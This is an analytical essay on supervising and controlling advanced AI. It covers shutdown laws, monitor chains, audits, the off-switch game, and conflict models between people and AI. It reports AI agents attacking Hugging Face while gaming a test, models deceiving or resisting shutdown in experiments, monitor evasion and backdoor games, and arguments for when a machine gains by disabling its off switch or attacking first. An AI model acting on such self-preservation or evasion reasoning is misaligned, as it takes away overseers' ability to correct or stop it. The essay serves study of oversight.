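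The AI Kill Switch Act would specify in advance what evidence could justify a shutdown order. One trigger is unintended behaviour by an AI system that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, which is fairly easy to establish but only after the harm is done. Others are a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, concealing its actions or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. These signs can appear before anyone is hurt, but they are harder to interpret, since almost any software fault could count as an unintended goal.

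A stop that does more damage should require more evidence. An engineer on duty should be able to halt a single agent on suspicion, since a mistake would lose only a few hours' work. Disabling a model that hospitals use should require independent evidence and a decision by someone outside the company. If the danger is growing too fast to wait for these, officials could order a short stop on weaker evidence, and the order would expire unless they produced something better. Mistaken stops would do less harm if the hospitals had rehearsed working without the model, so officials could accept more of them.

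## Can auditors, laws and other machines supervise what people cannot follow?

Someone has to notice that a model is dangerous before anyone can stop it. The most familiar safeguard is a person who reviews a machine's decisions and can reject them.

The EU's AI Act relies on such people for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or act as safety components in lifts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. The law does not generally require a person to approve each decision. But when a system identifies people remotely, for example by recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border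 authorities. The rules start to apply in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that the law divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and those that use it, and questions whether requiring awareness is enough. A provider might comply by putting a warning in the manual, but people who read it can still trust the machine too much.

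Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Only five radiologists were in that group, so its figures are rough.

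Reviewers might miss a larger share of a machine's errors as the machine improves, because people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking carefully. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools if half the images contained one, but 30 per cent if only one image in a hundred did.

Reviewers also run out of time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 recorded actions in less than five days. At 30 seconds per action, one reviewer would have needed 147 hours without a break, longer than the attack lasted. Checking a random sample is quicker, but a reviewer who checks 5 per cent of actions and recognises half of the harmful ones in that sample will catch only 2.5 per cent of all harmful actions. Sampling is enough to estimate how often an agent misbehaves, but it won't reliably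 stop a single disastrous action.

### Machines that supervise machines

Software can read every action, so companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI. A monitor much weaker than the model it watches may be easy to fool. One proposed solution is a chain of supervisors. People first check a model that is just capable enough to be hard to follow. Once they trust it, they use it to check a slightly stronger model, and so on up to the strongest.

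Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such a chain would work. They had language models play four games, each with a supervisor and one or more opponents, and rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the opponent's rating in a game is H and the supervisor's is G, the supervisor wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

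Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a supervisor rated 400 points below its opponent wins 9 per cent of the time. The researchers also took a general rating for each model from a website where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer. They then fitted lines to show how skill at each role in each game changes with that general rating.

The table gives their estimates for a chain that starts with a trusted model and ends with one 400 general points stronger. The estimates assume the best number of links for each game.

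| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out which other player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debating models is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that a model has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

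A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the result for Debate is barely better than guessing. In the other games, success generally falls further as the gap in ability grows. Greater general ability improved the judges in Debate but not the debaters. In Backdoor Code it helped the attackers more, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, though these were no better hidden.

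Adding links makes each gap smaller, but every link has to hold, so each one is another chance to fail. Whether longer chains help depends on how much the task favours the supervisor. Suppose that general ability helps both sides equally, and that a supervisor has no advantage over an equally able opponent. By the formula above, a single link across a gap of 400 points then succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and a chain of two succeeds only 6 per cent of the time. Now suppose the task gives the supervisor an advantage of 1,500 points and the gap is 2,000. One link succeeds 5 per cent of the time, but a chain of ten succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Long chains are therefore promising for tasks where finding a deception is much easier than creating one.

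These results do not measure real supervision. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and a staged escape differs from a real one. The backdoors were simpler than those in real attacks. The calculation for the chain treats the links as independent, so it leaves out errors that pass from one supervisor to the next.

Even a reliable chain may not stay reliable for long if people have to extend it to each new generation of models. Engels and colleagues calculate how long it takes for the chance of keeping control to fall to half, assuming that any failure is permanent. If each extension has a 10 per cent chance of failing, it takes between six and seven generations. With a new generation every four months, that is a little over two years.

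### Shared blind spots

Adding a second checker seems an easy way to improve supervision. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults and their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But if the second is a copy of the first and behaves in the same way, the pair still misses 10 per cent. Between these extremes, two checkers that each miss a share *m* of faults both miss a share

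m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. With *m* at 10 per cent and *r* at 0.5, the pair misses 5.5 per cent, more than five times as many as two independent checkers.

Even people who work separately tend to make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, so several programmers got them wrong.

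AI models have more in common than those programmers did, because developers train them on much of the same text and often use one model's output to train another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, well above chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. Buying a monitor from a competitor may therefore provide less protection than expected.

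Shared blind spots can also mislead people about how many faults remain. If two independent checkers find *a* and *b* faults, with *c* in common, the total number of faults is roughly *a* × *b* / *c*. For example, if each finds 90 and they have 81 in common, there are probably about 100 faults. Two identical checkers would find the same 90, so the formula would give a total of 90, implying that no faults remained even if both checkers had missed some. A company should therefore choose a second checker that works differently from the first, such as a program that verifies a formal proof or an engineer who compares the agent's report with the actual state of the servers.

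### Safety cases

Institutions can supervise a company without checking each decision its machines make. They can ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain what could go wrong and why its precautions are sufficient, and the regulator looks for gaps in the argument.

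Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe four arguments that an AI company could make in a safety case. It could argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would stop the model from causing one, that the model will not try to cause one, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged the model safe. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but companies are losing it as models get stronger. Astra, for example, can already find unknown security flaws. The last argument brings back the problem of the chain of supervisors.

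A regulator needs enough expertise to notice what a safety case omits, because the company that writes the case wants it accepted. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case, completed not long before, had missed the danger. The people responsible for the safety case had treated it as paperwork because they largely assumed that the aircraft must be safe after more than 30 years of service.

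### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see tests that go badly, warnings that staff ignore and models the company has not released. Amodei proposes giving them employee-like access for this purpose. They also need enough technical knowledge to recognise what matters.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and moves them after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Inspectors on site can still miss a problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had resident inspectors, discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission had let the owner postpone an inspection that would have revealed the damage, and its inspector general later found that concern about the cost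 to the owner had influenced the decision.

AI evaluators can come under similar pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they can keep working together, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An evaluator who needs a company's permission may lose access by publishing a finding the company dislikes. The experts advising California therefore suggested that the state might assign evaluators to companies.

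An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this idea. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported that emissions were just below the legal limit. For a randomly selected group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The study cannot show how much each change contributed. Remeasuring smoke is also easier than deciding whether a model would resist shutdown.

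### What the law requires in late 2026

The laws now in force or approved rely mainly on companies to describe and manage their own risks, though the laws differ in how much outsiders can check.

| Law or agreement | Main requirement | Outside check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | The European Commission can demand information and evaluate models | Commission able to enforce since August |
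| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | Annual independent audit | Signed; main duties begin in 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | No compulsory annual audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors must meet standards of independence | Companies choose whether to have an audit | Signed; state preparing to register auditors |
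| White House accord | Internal controls and oversight by a team and a board committee | Independent auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The full duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These companies' frameworks must cover risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. Covering internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test.

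The auditor checks whether a company complies with its framework, so a company that follows a weak framework perfectly could pass. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports an objection from TechNet, a trade association, that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's sponsor in the House replied that specialist firms and large accountancy firms could do the work. These firms can check whether a company carried out the tests it promised, but this doesn't establish that those were the right tests.

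The penalties also differ greatly. Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million per violation. For general-purpose models, the EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU limit is $600 million.

After 2028, California's AB 1405 will require anyone who conducts an audit needed for compliance with the state's AI laws to register first. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade of auditor, which the state will approve. These auditors may take payment from the company they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The text in GovBuddy's *SB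 813* does not require any company to have an audit.

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents the law as a way to collect evidence while the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to know which precautions work. The state's November proposals would add state baseline standards and independent tests throughout training and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Evaluators would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. That would be valuable because outsiders currently cannot check some of the most important claims about AI. The proposals still need the legislature's approval.

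The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to have an outside auditor assess their controls. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company that chose an undemanding auditor could keep its promise without learning much. A board committee that receives bad news directly might still help such a company, since OpenAI's managers failed to understand several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

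### Liability and insurance

Liability gives companies a reason to take precautions but lets them choose which ones. A regulator doesn't have to understand a model in advance, because after someone is hurt, a court examines what happened. The court still needs records good enough to show what the model did and whether the company should have prevented it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Under SB 813, a court in such a case can consider that a company was audited, but the audit doesn't determine the outcome.

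Liability works badly when the possible damage exceeds the company's value. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. If it considers only its own money, it will not spend $200 million on a precaution that would prevent the damage. Liability is also useless against a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to sue.

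Compulsory insurance can help. An insurer has to pay for damage that would bankrupt a company it insures, so it has a reason to inspect the company's precautions beforehand. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in the United States in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. It could do this well because boilers exploded often enough for engineers to learn why. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on.

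Insurers also need losses that don't all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect to pay about $100 million and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the firms use the same AI model and the losses come from one fault in it, the insurer usually pays nothing, but one year in a hundred it owes $10 billion. In the 1950s, American insurers would cover only a small part of the damage a nuclear accident might cause, so in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability and promised public money. This made nuclear power possible but weakened the financial pressure on plant owners.

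### When is a supervisor worth trusting?

People may never understand how a frontier model works, but they can trust a supervisor instead and find out how often it catches faults, which is easier. They can measure this for human reviewers, auditors and AI monitors without examining the model's internals.

The most direct way to test a supervisor is to plant faults and see whether it finds them. In 2015 undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry fake weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints and succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. Travellers had seen careful searches for years and could not have known how poorly the searches worked. Regulators could test supervisors in the same way by inserting harmful actions into an agent's records at times the supervisor isn't told, then publishing how many it missed.

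A good result shows only that the supervisor finds the kinds of faults that testers thought of. If a model is far more capable than the testers, it may misbehave in ways they could not think of. Evaluators can reduce this problem by recording predictions of what a model will and won't do before its release, so that others can compare them with later incidents. But disasters are rare, so there are few chances to check predictions about them, and each new model makes earlier results less relevant.

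The supervisor's independence needs testing too. An auditor may find serious faults but omit or understate them to keep a customer. If an auditor has approved every model it has examined, outsiders cannot tell whether the models were safe or the auditor was lenient. They can find out only if someone the company did not choose repeats some of the work, as the researchers arranged in Gujarat.

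## Why might control of a capable machine become a contest of force?

Auditors and monitors can discover that a machine is going wrong, but someone then has to correct it. Normally people can give it new instructions or, if it is an AI model, retrain it. These methods may fail if people cannot follow what the machine is doing, predict how it will respond or persuade it to change course. People can then only take away what it physically needs, such as its power, chips or network connections. A machine with goals of its own would have a reason to protect these things. Control would become a contest of force, won by whichever side can physically stop the other, damage it or deny it resources.

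Wiener traced the problem to what people want from machines, which he compared to what owners want from slaves. He thought slavery was wrong because it is cruel, but he also thought it was contradictory. An owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be useful and who always obeys, yet "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers must have dominated the duller Romans who owned them. The Greek would not have needed force, and a fight would have begun only if the Roman noticed and tried to take back control.

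### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose checkers program was Wiener's main evidence, replied to him in *Science* four months later. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules.

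This described the machines of 1960 better than it describes today's AI models, whose developers do not write the rules the models use to choose their actions. But even if Samuel was right, subsidiary intentions may be enough to cause a conflict. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch coffee. The robot will fail if anyone switches it off on the way, so staying on becomes a subsidiary aim, although nobody asked for it and the robot has no fear of death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give a machine this reason to preserve itself.

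Researchers have since found that some AI models deceive people or resist shutdown in tests. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites this as a reason to treat loss of control as an urgent concern.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the model, a robot is trying to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much a proposed action is worth to her. It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

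Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 7 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20). If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth more, 9 on average, because she allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is perfectly rational, a robot that shares her aims never gains by disabling the switch, and it loses by doing so if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

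Now suppose she judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if *e* is below about 0.18. If she is wrong one time in five, the robot serves her better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

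The better the robot is at judging its own actions, the fewer mistakes the person can make before the robot does better by acting without waiting for her. If it puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent instead of 10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is her error rate, so waiting is better only if she is wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. People who supervise increasingly capable machines are likely to make more mistakes because they understand less of what they see.

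The kind of mistake she makes also matters. If she approves everything, the robot loses nothing by asking. If she catches every bad action but also blocks more than 22 per cent of the good ones, the robot does better by bypassing her. Letting any one of several people stop the robot makes this worse, because it leads to more unnecessary stops.

A perfectly rational person can make the same mistakes if the robot knows things she doesn't, as *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows. The problem also doesn't depend on these particular numbers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out what the robot will do given any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that its choice depends on just five statistics.

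Designers could make the robot less sure of its judgement, so that it waits more often. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In their model, the robot can learn the value of the action only from the person. They point out that if it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

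The model also assumes that the robot wants what is best for the person. If an action is worth 10 to a machine regardless of how it affects people, the machine gets 10 by acting, but gets 10 by waiting only if people allow the action. It can never gain by waiting, and it stands to lose more when people are better at spotting harm. Such a machine would leave its off switch alone only for some other reason, such as the risk of losing a fight or the prospect of getting something from people that it could not get alone.

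### A prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider whether the law could supply such a reason. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. They assume its goals differ somewhat from people's, that it can reason strategically and that it has moderate power. The law can make a difference only in this middle range of power, because people can reliably control a weak system and an overwhelmingly strong one could defeat them whenever it chose. Salib and Goldstein expect most AI systems to fall in this range in the short and medium term.

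Under current law an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it will want to retrain or replace the system, and the police and courts will support the company. Either step would stop the system from achieving its own goals. The system therefore has a reason to strike first, against both the company and everyone who would take its side.

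In Salib and Goldstein's model, the two players, people and AI, can each attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for people includes shutting down or retraining the AI. Ignoring means just pursuing one's own goals. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to people and the second is the payoff to AI.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
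|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People ignore AI | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If AI doesn't attack, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. People do better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for AI. Each side therefore attacks and gets 1,000, although both would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

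Salib and Goldstein say that only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. But that ranking is open to question because it assumes that a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace. If people relied on the AI so heavily that destroying it left them with a payoff of only 2,500, they would do better to leave it alone as long as it left them alone. Depending on a machine therefore gives people less reason to attack it. Similarly, a machine that needed people to maintain its power stations would have less reason to attack them.

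### Why bargains fail

"Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, examines why states sometimes fail to agree on terms even when fighting would badly hurt both sides. His reasoning can be applied to people and machines.

Suppose people and a machine are competing for the same 100 units of computing power. People would win a fight with probability 0.7, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. On average, a fight would then leave people with 60 units and the machine with 20. Any agreement that gives people between 60 and 80 units and the machine the rest is better for both sides than fighting.

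Fearon's first explanation for the failure to agree is hidden information. If the machine thinks its chance of winning is 0.6 instead of 0.3, it expects 50 units from a fight and will not accept less. People still want at least 60, and there are only 100 to share. The two sides could compare evidence, but people would then repair the security flaw the machine planned to use, and the machine would find their monitoring easier to evade. Each side could also gain by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

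People and machines may also be unable to make binding promises to each other. A firm that breaks a contract can expect its customer to sue, but Salib and Goldstein point out that if either people or machines broke a promise not to destroy the other, the side that was destroyed could not sue.

Promises are especially hard to keep when the balance of power is changing. Suppose the 100 units are available every year, and people's chance of winning a fight will fall from 0.7 this year to 0.2 next year. If they fight now, they can expect the equivalent of 60 units a year, or 600 over ten years. If they wait, a fight next year would be worth only 10 a year, so the machine could then offer them little more than that. Even if it gave them all 100 units this year, they would end up with only about 190 over the ten years. The machine might sincerely offer 65 a year permanently, which both sides would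 prefer to a fight now, but once it was stronger, nothing would force it to keep giving them that much.

The machine's position could also be getting weaker. If a model's developer plans to replace it within a few months, the model may have little to gain by waiting. Slower AI development would ease both problems, because the balance of power would change less between agreements.

Fearon's theory explains how rational opponents can end up fighting, but it doesn't predict that they will. The United States, for example, overtook Britain as the leading industrial power without a war between them. The theory also shows that people can lose from dependence even if nobody fights. Suppose that hospitals and water supplies in the example relied on the machine, so that fighting would do people 50 units of damage instead of 10. They would then accept as little as 20 units to avoid a fight. With a good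 fallback, they could insist on more.

### Would legal rights remove the reason to fight?

Salib and Goldstein reject imposing legal duties on AI and punishing violations, because a system that already expects people to shut it down has little more to lose. They also doubt that a right not to be shut down arbitrarily would be enough, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable. The right would also benefit AI only at people's expense, so whether it led to peace would depend heavily on the initial payoffs.

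They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. People might, for instance, give an AI computing power to use for its own purposes in exchange for a cancer cure. Courts could enforce agreements of this size, and both sides would gain from each one. A side that destroyed its partner would lose all the gains from future trade.

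Using the payoffs in the table, one can work out how valuable the trade would have to be. Let V be the value to each side of all future trade, which both lose if either attacks. Lasting peace is then worth 3,000 + V to each side, against 5,000 for a successful surprise attack, so V has to be more than 2,000. Even then, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. So each side also has to trust the other. If it puts the chance that the other will stay peaceful at *q*, it does better by staying peaceful only if

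q > 1,000 / (V − 1,000)

With V at 3,000, *q* has to be above 50 per cent, but with V at 11,000, 10 per cent is enough. Peace therefore requires less trust when there is more trade, but it still requires some. Salib and Goldstein note that countries that trade heavily with one another may be less likely to go to war, but Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914.

Trade also protects people only if they can sell something that the machine could not provide for itself more cheaply. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage may give people something to sell long after machines surpass them at every task. Suppose a machine can earn $1,000 an hour doing research and does bookkeeping five times as fast as a person. It still gains by hiring a bookkeeper at any wage below $200 an hour, because this frees its time for research. But this assumes that the machine's time is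 scarce. If it can run another copy of itself for $2 an hour, it will pay a person no more than 40 cents an hour. People would still have a comparative advantage, but they might not earn enough to live on.

Property would also give a machine more power. It could rent computers, hire people and pay lawyers, so every successful trade might improve its chances in a later fight. That could bring back the problem of shifting power. But a machine that owned something could be made to pay for its misconduct, whereas threatening to shut it down deters it little if it expects to be shut down anyway. Salib and Goldstein therefore see these rights as a precondition for legal duties that courts could enforce against AI. Their proposal does not help with a system that could defeat people at little risk to itself, because such a system might need nothing from them.

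### Measures of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, assesses what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. The table summarises the three options it examines.

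| Measure | Why it might fail | What it could do to people |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Buildings and modern equipment may provide enough protection | Cripple power and communications, and provoke nuclear retaliation by countries that took it for an attack |
| Shutting down the internet | Data can take many other routes, and much of the network is outside American control | Disrupt finance, public safety and the control of essential services |
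| Releasing specialised AI to destroy the rogue system or take over its computing power | The technology is speculative and might lose to the system it was fighting | Create a second AI that people cannot control |

Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable. Each could also leave people less able to keep fighting. An electromagnetic pulse might harm people more than the AI if the AI had protected robots or backup copies. Shutting down the internet might stop the AI from spreading further, but people would have to find and remove the existing copies without the internet to coordinate their work.

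Specialised AI seems more likely to work, but it raises Wiener's problem again. An AI with enough independence to defeat the rogue system might be hard to control, and restrictions that kept it obedient might make it too weak to win. It could still have an important advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal capacity from many scattered machines.

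Vermeer recommends that governments plan with their partners before a crisis, since coordinated local action may do more good and less damage than a single worldwide measure. Above all, he says, they should prevent such a crisis. Gruetzemacher argues that most research already focuses on prevention and neglects how to respond if it fails. He separates cases in which people could regain control by making extreme sacrifices from those in which they could not regain it. He argues that the second kind calls for immediate investment in resilience to limit what an AI could attack.

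A government would also have to know what it was fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played a committee advising the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who was responsible. If an attack as hard to trace as the one on Hugging Face did serious damage, a government might retaliate against the wrong country.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

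The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to plan around a struggle with machines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should remain in control of, and that its effects depend on how institutions adopt it. They agree that AI may transform society, but they consider electricity and the internet normal technologies too.

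They expect adoption to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and change how people worked. If AI spreads in a similar way, people will have time to notice failures while they are still small.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. A brilliant machine may be able to do very little if nobody gives it access to anything important. People would expect a system to perform reliably in less critical work before they put it in charge of something important. A system that carried out its instructions in absurdly harmful ways would probably fail at that stage.

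Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control a machine even if its aims do not fully match theirs. Engineers already build reasonably safe systems from parts they don't fully trust, by limiting what each part can reach, monitoring it and adding mechanisms that stop it when something goes wrong. As machines do more of the work, more human jobs would consist of supervising them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI to a few organisations, because concentrating AI could create new dangers. If they are right, limiting what a machine can reach will usually contain a problem before cutting power or destroying chips becomes the only option.

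*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits and that controlling it is enough even if its aims differ from people's. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. At the software company that set out to double its output, AI was writing most of the code changes within a year, which is not slow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had internet access that nobody had decided to give them.

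But that attack can be understood without a new theory of conflict between people and machines. The agents were looking for ways to pass a test, and OpenAI used ordinary security work to repair the flaws it later found. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach suits systems of this kind, but it is much less certain to work on a machine that is better at finding flaws than the engineers who set its limits.

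### Motives and responsibility

A further objection is that talk of a contest with machines treats tools as if they had motives and distracts from the people who build and use them. Samuel (1981) still held this view two decades after his exchange with Wiener. He thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified, and complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He held this view although he also wrote that computers had exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information and would soon take over many tasks people had thought only they could do.

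The argument about off switches applies even if a machine has no feelings or will. A chess program protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely, and an opponent who ignores this will play badly. But describing a machine as protecting something can lead people to the wrong remedy. A program that doesn't stop on command may have a simple fault or conflicting instructions, and engineers should rule these out before concluding that it is protecting itself.

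The objection is stronger on responsibility. "People" are a single player in Salib and Goldstein's game, but in practice a company decides what to build, what to connect it to and when to replace it. Salib and Goldstein point out that the company gets the benefits of shutting down a system, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on others. Describing the result as a conflict between humanity and AI could make the company look like one more victim. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, that description would draw attention away from the warnings OpenAI missed.

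Legal rights for AI could make it easier to avoid responsibility. A company might give dangerous work to a system that owned very little and tell anyone harmed to sue the system, much as some owners use companies with no assets to avoid liability. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the company liable as well. Employers are already liable for much of the harm their employees do at work, even though employees have wills of their own. A court could treat an AI company the same way without deciding whether its agents had motives. The court could order the company to pay for the damage, but could not make the company stop an agent it no longer controlled.

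## Would people end up fighting one another over the technology?

People can end up fighting over a technology even when it does what it is told. If a city's hospitals rely on it, anyone who tries to stop it endangers the patients. Someone who thinks the same technology may kill everyone will see the people who keep it running as the danger. Each side can believe it is acting in self-defence. In Butler's novel *Erewhon*, a quarrel of this kind became a civil war.

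Real quarrels over technology have usually been more one-sided, because governments tend to support the owners. When English textile workers broke machines in 1812, Parliament made the offence punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected districts. Owners may not need soldiers if other people depend on the technology, because they can threaten to withhold it.

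### How a hub becomes a weapon

A state with power over a hub in a shared network can watch what passes through it or cut its opponents off. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article of that name. They pointed out that networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hub that everyone already uses. Many people had instead expected trade and shared networks to make countries equally dependent on one another, and so more peaceful.

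The United States has used SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, both to gather intelligence and to put pressure on another country. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In March 2012, SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks on the orders of the European Union, which was under American pressure. Along with an oil embargo, this helped to cut Iran's oil exports by about half. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and most of its banks rejoined SWIFT the following year. When the United States abandoned the nuclear agreement in 2018, the EU opposed the new American sanctions but could not stop SWIFT from suspending several Iranian banks again, even though SWIFT is based on EU territory.

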